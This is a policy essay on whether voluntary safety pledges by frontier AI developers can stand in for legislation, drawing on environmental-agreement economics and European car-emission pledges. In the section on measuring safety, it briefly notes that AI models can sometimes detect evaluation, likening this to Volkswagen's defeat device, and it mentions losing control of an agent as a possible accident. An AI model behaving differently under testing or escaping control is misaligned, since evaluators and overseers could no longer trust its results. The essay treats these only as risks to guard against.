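| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

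The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) started out with Republican support. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title dealt with frontier AI. A separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July and names Obernolte as its sponsor.

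How credible a threat these bills pose depends on *p* in the payment formula, which for a federal law is the chance that Congress passes a bill multiplied by the chance that the bill then gets past the president. Trump opposes legislation on AI safety, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Suppose a company thinks Congress has a 50 percent chance of passing a strict bill in the next two years, and that such a bill would have a 10 percent chance of getting past Trump. Then *p* is 5 percent. If complying would cost the company 100 and fighting the bill would cost 5, the most it would pay to avoid the law is 0.05 × 100 + 5 = 10. An accord made up mostly of things the companies already do would cost well under that.

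Timing also weakens the threat. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses, so sponsors will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Trump signed it on the last day of this Congress, they would not apply until July 2028.

Some Republicans want binding rules. On the day of the accord, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called in the Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before release, as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement had in May. Another serious incident could also quickly change the odds of legislation. Schatz said that if a catastrophe involving AI struck before the November election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that a country without a settled process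 would respond to such an event with hasty, indiscriminate rules. If they are right, developers have a reason to want a moderate law now, to reduce the risk of a harsher one later.

OpenAI had at least proposed a federal law, publishing a blueprint for one in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint provision by provision. A federal law could even save developers money if it replaced the separate laws of California and New York, and Cruz wants any federal standard to address those laws. But none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so they don't offer companies relief from state rules in exchange for accepting federal ones. The Republicans whose votes the sponsors need also want that trade.

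For now the firms face more pressure from outside Washington. The EU can fine them over their general-purpose models, California is suing OpenAI, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, two days before the bills in Congress lapse.

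## What makes a deal hold, and whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Economists have studied such deals most closely in environmental policy. Japan began using them locally in the 1960s and European governments followed in the 1970s, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011). Firms often promised a specific target, such as a percentage cut in emissions, so researchers could check years later whether they had met it.

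### What a threat can buy

The payment formula gives the most money a firm will pay to avoid a law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998; earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, 1997) models the same bargain for a firm that offers effort instead of money. In the model, a regulator asks a polluter to cut emissions voluntarily, and if the two cannot agree, the legislature imposes a cut with probability *p*. The firm accepts any deal that costs it no more, on average, than waiting for the law, and the regulator accepts any deal that leaves society at least as well off, on average, as waiting would.

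Suppose each ton of pollution removed is worth 20 to the public, and removing *a* tons costs the firm *a*². The best cut is ten tons, because the tenth ton costs 19 to remove and an eleventh would cost 21. A law requiring that cut would cost the firm 100 and leave society 100 better off. If the law has a 36 percent chance of passing, refusing a deal costs the firm 36 on average, so it will agree to remove up to six tons. Waiting for the law is worth 36 to society on average, the same as a deal for two tons (40 in benefits minus 4 in costs). Any deal between two and six tons therefore suits both sides.

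| Chance of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts | Average cut with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2 tons | 6 tons | 3.6 tons |
| 64% | 4 tons | 8 tons | 6.4 tons |
| 96% | 8 tons | 9.8 tons | 9.6 tons |

Bargaining power decides where in this range the deal falls. At 36 percent, a regulator who can make a final offer gets the firm to remove six tons, more than the law would achieve on average. If the firm can make the final offer, it removes only two. So the same threat can produce a deal that is better or worse for the environment than waiting for the law.

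A more likely law raises both limits. The deal can reach the full ten tons if it is also cheaper for the firm than the law. For example, if the law would cost the firm another 25 in paperwork that a deal avoids, the firm would agree to ten tons once the chance of a law reached 80 percent. Segerson and Miceli conclude that the ideal cut is possible, though not guaranteed, when a law is likely enough. With several firms, each can benefit from leaving the others to make the cuts that keep the law away, and this free-riding makes a deal less likely.

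### Europe's carmakers promise 140 grams

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. Member governments wanted 120 grams by 2010. The European Parliament asked for legal limits and objected to a voluntary deal, but the Commission negotiated one anyway. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), on behalf of 11 carmakers, promised an average of 140 grams by 2008, with no targets for individual companies.

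In a text attached to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), ACEA said it assumed that its promise, as long as it was kept, was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation. The Commission kept its right to propose a law. In its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999), it said it intended to propose legislation if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, judged mainly against a range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003.

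Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach 140 grams by 2009. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the results, in grams per kilometer:

| Manufacturers | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | **152.3** | 145.1 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | **142.6** |
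| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | **141.8** |

The bold figures are for the year each group had promised to reach 140. The Japanese and Koreans came close, partly because the recession changed what people bought. The Europeans missed by 12 grams, after making about three-quarters of the promised cut from the 1995 average.

The 2003 checkpoint was too easy. A straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to the target of 140 in 2008 passes through about 158 in 2003. ACEA's members were at 162.5, above that line but comfortably below the Commission's test of 165 to 170. They then needed to cut 4.5 grams a year to reach the target, but cut only 2.8 grams in total over the next three years.

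Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, reports in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that it was clear by 2006 that ACEA would fail, and that this led to binding targets. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law. Emissions then fell faster, by 12 grams between 2007 and 2009. Transport & Environment attributes the new fuel-saving models of those years to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes, so the law explains only part of the drop.

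*Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for all new cars, phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Manufacturers could meet their targets jointly only by formally joining a pool, whose manager had to pay any penalty. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay for every car it sold: €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A manufacturer that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would owe €235 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, which would raise the bill to €475 million. The Commission also had to publish each manufacturer's result every year.

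The deal did contribute something to the law. EU governments had built a system to monitor new cars' emissions from their own data, partly to check the promise, and that experience helped shape how compliance was measured under the regulation. But the European Parliament had asked for legal limits in 1997, and they did not apply in full until 2015.

### Programs with weaker threats

Few environmental programs could match the carmakers' deal, which had an exact target, official data and a written threat. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the assurance that a company would receive "no special scrutiny" if it stayed out.

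Releases fell by more than the goals called for. But the program measured cuts from 1988, so cuts made before it existed counted toward the goals. Other rules, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also already required some of the reductions. Several studies linked participation to lower releases, but another, which left out two chemicals covered by the Protocol, found that participants released more.

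The economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected case studies of seven voluntary environmental programs in a 2007 book, comparing what firms did with an estimate of what they would have done without the programs. They summarize the book in *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, published in Resources.

| Program | Pressure on firms | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
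| 33/50, United States | Publicity and a perceived threat of rules | Up to 28%, but disputed |
| Energy agreements, Denmark | Firms repaid a tax rebate in full if they broke the agreement | 2–8% |
| Climate agreements, United Kingdom | Part of a package with an energy tax | Modest |
| Climate declaration, German cement industry | No threat of a law at first | About the same rate of improvement as in the previous 20 years |
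| Climate Wise, United States | Technical help and recognition | Indistinguishable from zero after two years |

The energy programs typically changed emissions by around 5 percent. Stronger incentives brought in far more participants but changed what each one did only slightly. German industry met most of its goals five years early because the goals were easy. Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that voluntary programs are useful where a law lacks support or will take years, but hard to defend where officials want "major changes in behavior."

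Other reviews are no more favorable. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) found the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of American programs in an analysis reported in Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall suggested that some companies outside the programs had set themselves stronger goals than the programs required.

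These percentages do not apply directly to AI. Companies already had a reason to save energy because it costs money, so a program could add little. Nobody charges AI developers for the risk their models create, so a deal may have more effect on what they do. The evidence on easy targets does apply, because AI developers have also promised many things they were already doing.

### Signing to gain time

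In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, Glachant (2004) explains why firms sign promises they do not keep. Earlier models assumed that firms complied once they signed. Glachant assumes a deal is not legally binding, so the only punishment for breaking it is the law that the deal postponed.

Suppose the pending law would cost a firm 100, including what it would spend on lobbying, and could not arrive until three years after the firm broke a voluntary deal. If the firm cares only 70 percent as much about a cost three years away as about one today, the threat of the law is equivalent to a cost of 70 now. The firm will keep a promise that costs 60 but break one that costs 90. It will still sign the more expensive deal, because delaying the law saves it 30. In Glachant's model, a firm is therefore willing to sign any deal, so its signature is not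 evidence that it will comply.

Lobbying has two opposite effects on deals in this model. If a legislature gives in easily to lobbyists, its law will be weak, so a deal looks better. But a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the deal, so firms are more likely to break it. Glachant finds that deals do the most good when lobbying has a moderate influence, and recommends using them selectively.

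The threat also has to continue after firms have done what they promised. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study farms whose runoff pollutes the same lake or river. The regulator announces in advance that it will impose a tax if the water misses a quality target. If the threat applied for only one year, farmers who met the target would stop making any effort the next year. Renewing it each year can keep them meeting the target without the regulator ever having to collect the tax.

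The timing of the tax also matters. When it applies only to future pollution, a farmer who expects the neighbors to fail can save money by doing nothing this year. If the tax also covers the year of the failure, doing nothing no longer saves money, and Segerson and Wu show that the regulator can then set the tax so that meeting the target at the lowest cost is the only stable outcome. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory experiments in which results depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could talk to each other.

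### Five conditions

The environmental evidence and the technology cases point to the same five conditions for a deal to last. Outsiders must be able to measure the promise, and the threat of legislation must remain after firms sign. The firms should be few enough to notice when one of them cheats, and leaving the market must cost them more than complying. Finally, a remedy must still be able to repair the damage after a breach.

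| Condition | European carmakers, 1998 | Google in Canada, 2023 | American frontier AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable promise | Yes, in grams per kilometer | Yes, in dollars | Mostly no |
| Lasting threat | Yes, though a law took years | Yes, the duty to bargain returns | Weak in Congress, stronger in some states |
| Few firms | 11, plus Japanese and Korean makers | One | About six leaders, with rivals outside |
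| Costly exit | Yes | Yes, though Google threatened it | Yes, in large markets |
| Remedy after breach | A stricter law | Arbitration | None in the pledges |

#### Measuring safety

Anyone can check whether Google paid C$100 million, but safety effort is harder to verify because it has no comparable unit. Even the researchers who scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments could mostly count only what the companies had published.

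Officials can count inputs, such as how many days outside testers had access to a model or how quickly a company reported an incident. A company can do well on these measures without becoming much safer, for example by giving testers plenty of time but too little information. Tests of the models themselves measure safety more directly, but a good result can mislead. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognized the official laboratory test and reduced some pollutants only then. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, even though no one programmed them to.

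Glachant's problem gets worse when there is no way to measure whether a firm has kept its promise. The firm in the example could expect to be caught if it broke its promise. If officials had only a 50 percent chance of noticing, the threat would be worth 35 instead of 70, and the firm would no longer keep the promise that cost 60.

#### A threat that lasts

The threat of legislation is weak at the US federal level, where Congress has passed no frontier AI law and the president opposes one. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws, so a company that abandons a voluntary promise there still has some legal duties. But these laws largely leave the details of the most demanding safety work to the companies.

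Delay is also more valuable to an AI developer than it was to a carmaker. European manufacturers took years to design a new engine and knew that a law in 2012 would apply to cars they were already planning. An AI company may release several generations of models before a law takes effect. If it expects to establish its lead in the next two years, it will care little about a penalty that comes in the third year.

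#### Few firms, but not all of them

The small number of leading developers is an advantage because they can all meet in one room, and each has the expertise to judge whether the others' claims are plausible. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a joint target, and finds that a subgroup of firms has reason to join a deal even though others free-ride.

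A deal that only some developers join does more against some AI risks than others. Suppose six developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of a serious accident, such as losing control of an agent. The chance of at least one accident is about 6 percent. If five of them cut their own risk to 0.1 percent and the sixth does nothing, that chance falls to about 1.5 percent. But someone who wants help with a weapon can use the sixth company's model, so the same deal may do very little against deliberate misuse.

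Developers outside the deal include foreign companies, some of which signed earlier pledges and ignored them. They also include companies that publish their models' weights, which lets users remove the developer's safeguards. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American systems. Safeguards at the leading companies can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but a deal among those companies alone may not prevent it. A developer that slows down to keep its promise also risks losing customers to rivals that made none.

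#### The cost of exit

Meta could drop news in Canada and keep the rest of its business there, but an AI developer cannot drop the part of its service that creates the risk, because the same general abilities make the model useful. To escape a safety law, it would usually have to withdraw or delay its best models. That would be ruinous in the United States and expensive in the EU, so officials in both places have more leverage than Canada had over Meta. A smaller country has less leverage, since a company might lose little by releasing its newest models there a few months late.

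A company that leaves a voluntary deal usually gets only some bad publicity. The government's leverage comes from a law that still applies after the company has left, as the EU's rules did to X.

#### Harm that no later law can repair

When ACEA's members missed their target, new cars emitted about 12 grams per kilometer more than promised. The loss was real but gradual, and the EU could make up for some of it with a stricter limit. Late payment also hurts a newsroom, but the money still helps when it arrives.

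A failure in frontier AI could be sudden and permanent. Nobody can recover every copy of stolen model weights, and passing a strict law after an engineered pandemic would punish a company for breaking the deal without undoing the harm. Compensation is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it owns and has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

The penalty for breaking this kind of promise therefore has to follow an early, visible failure, such as a missed audit, late access for testers or a serious fault left unrepaired, before any harm occurs. A threat to legislate after a disaster is the wrong remedy because it takes effect too late.

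### The case for deals

The strongest reason to make deals anyway is that the alternative is often no law at all. A 5 percent improvement is small compared with what a good statute could achieve, but it is better than nothing. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), by the United Nations' panel on climate science, noted that governments can use voluntary agreements when other instruments face strong political opposition. AI legislation faces that kind of opposition in Washington in 2026. If lobbying would also weaken whatever Congress passed, a deal might require more than the law.

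Deals are fast. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California's law began to require such frameworks. In the meantime, companies learned to carry out the assessments these frameworks call for, and outsiders learned to criticize them.

Flexibility matters most when the standards are immature. If Congress had written the best biology tests of 2023 into a statute, developers would now have to run tests that their models pass easily and that no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. A company can replace a poor test in weeks. That freedom may also let it reach the same level of safety at lower cost, as Segerson and Miceli assume for pollution.

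Deals also give later laws something to build on. The EU based its car limits on years of monitoring, and SB 53 made the frameworks a legal duty. Legislators would have found it harder to require a document that no company had written. A deal can also cover companies in several countries at once, while a statute binds only those within one government's jurisdiction.

These arguments support deals that prepare the way for law more than deals that replace it. A fast promise is worth little if it delays a binding rule for a decade, and flexibility lets a company replace a good test as easily as a bad one. Officials can learn from a voluntary period only if companies have to show them what happened. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat, and nothing in the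 AI cases contradicts this view.

### Automatic backstops

The most direct improvement is to put the penalty into law first and let firms avoid it by keeping their promise. In Segerson and Wu's model, the regulator commits to the tax before farmers choose how much pollution to cut. For frontier AI, a statute could require any developer above a certain size to undergo government-run testing unless it has published an independent audit by a fixed date.

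The trigger for the law should need no political decision. Australia's news code depended on a minister who never acted, while Canada's law applied by default. The trigger should also apply to one company at a time. If one developer's failure triggered the law for all six, the careful developers would be penalized for something they didn't do, although they would also have a reason to put pressure on the careless one.

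A legislature that lacks the votes for the rule itself may still be able to pass a backstop, which should meet less resistance because a company that intends to keep its promise loses almost nothing by accepting it. Glachant's model shows that a signature alone reveals nothing about a company's intentions. Support for an automatic penalty reveals more, because a company that plans to break its promise has much more to lose from one.

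A government might also prefer to leave some doubt about whether it will regulate. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some circumstances the best policy is to regulate with some probability, and that firms cannot bargain such a threat away afterward. This may suit innovation in clean technology, where the worst result is slow progress, but it suits catastrophic risk poorly because a company may bet that the government won't act.

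### End dates and checkpoints

A deal needs an end date and a rule for what happens then. If an AI pledge lapses after two years, the companies are no longer bound by it. Google's Canadian exemption is better designed because the duty to bargain returns in 2029 unless the regulator grants another exemption.

ACEA's deal shows why checkpoints need to keep pace with the final target. The 2003 test was easier to meet than a steady path to that target, so the carmakers passed it while falling behind. A two-year AI deal could require a company to appoint its auditor within three months, publish the first audit within nine and fix the serious faults by the end of the first year. Each step would bring the company closer to the final duty, and officials would learn about a problem within months.

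Under short-term deals, companies would be negotiating almost constantly, and might hold back on long projects for which they would get no credit under any single deal. But a ten-year promise, like the carmakers', would outlast many generations of models.

### Audits that others can read

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment promised outside audits but did not promise to publish them. Complete reports could help attackers, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the auditor's opinion, the standards the auditor applied, the number of serious faults found and the number still unresolved. Officials could read the full reports in confidence.

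Denmark's energy agreements required a company to complete a verified energy audit and then, within three years, carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough to meet the agreement's criteria. The audit therefore determined what the company had to do. An AI deal could likewise require a company to repair every fault that its auditor rates as severe before it releases the model.

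An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays. A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one the next year. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. But auditors can only check a company against some standard, and if that standard is the company's own framework, an undemanding framework will produce a clean audit.

### Penalties by contract

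A government that cannot pass a law could still put safety terms into its contracts to buy AI services, or make tax breaks for data centers conditional on them. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the loss the breach might cause, and the loss from a missed safety test is hard to estimate. Taking back a benefit is simpler. Denmark made companies that broke their agreements repay their whole tax rebate.

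For a deal to hold, the benefit to the firm must be worth more than the promise costs. If a safety program costs a developer 50 a year and the government contract earns it 30 in profit, the developer will give up the contract rather than run the program. Officials must also be willing to enforce the contract, and an agency that relies on a company's model may hesitate to cut the company off. Even a severe penalty only makes firms keep the promise they made, however small, so Denmark's full repayment rule produced savings of only 2 to 8 percent.

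### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain now has to decide whether to seek promises or a law first. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December 2026, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill.

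There is a good argument for this order. Britain has only about 3 percent of the world's economy, so a developer could delay releasing its newest models there without losing much business. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and an agreement among them would reach many companies that a British law could not. It would also reduce the fear of losing customers to less careful rivals abroad, which companies give as a reason for weakening their promises.

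But G20 declarations do not legally bind governments, let alone companies, so the Compact would need national laws to give it force. The group also works by consensus, so any member can hold out for weaker wording. Leaders usually meet late in the year, so if a British bill waits for their agreement, Parliament may not pass it before 2028. Burnham warned in the same week that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and if he is right, a year or two is a long time to wait.

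Waiting also gives up an advantage that many officials in the earlier cases lacked. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a bill, so *p* in the payment formula is high whenever the government chooses to legislate. Buffy Wicks, by contrast, had to bargain with Google when a veto was likely. If Burnham puts the bill off, developers have less reason to offer anything now.

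The government could pursue both at once. It could introduce a short bill in 2027 on the same subjects as the Compact, requiring developers to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to new models, report serious incidents and publish the results of independent checks. The duties could start on a fixed date in 2028, so no minister would have to decide to apply them. If the G20 agreed on something better before then, Parliament could amend the law to match.

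A safety bill would expose Britain to the kind of American pressure that Australia and Canada faced over their news laws, and tariffs could cost Britain more than the law would cost developers. The United States would find it harder to justify such pressure if it had signed an agreement. But Britain would be in a stronger position to negotiate that agreement if a bill were already before Parliament.
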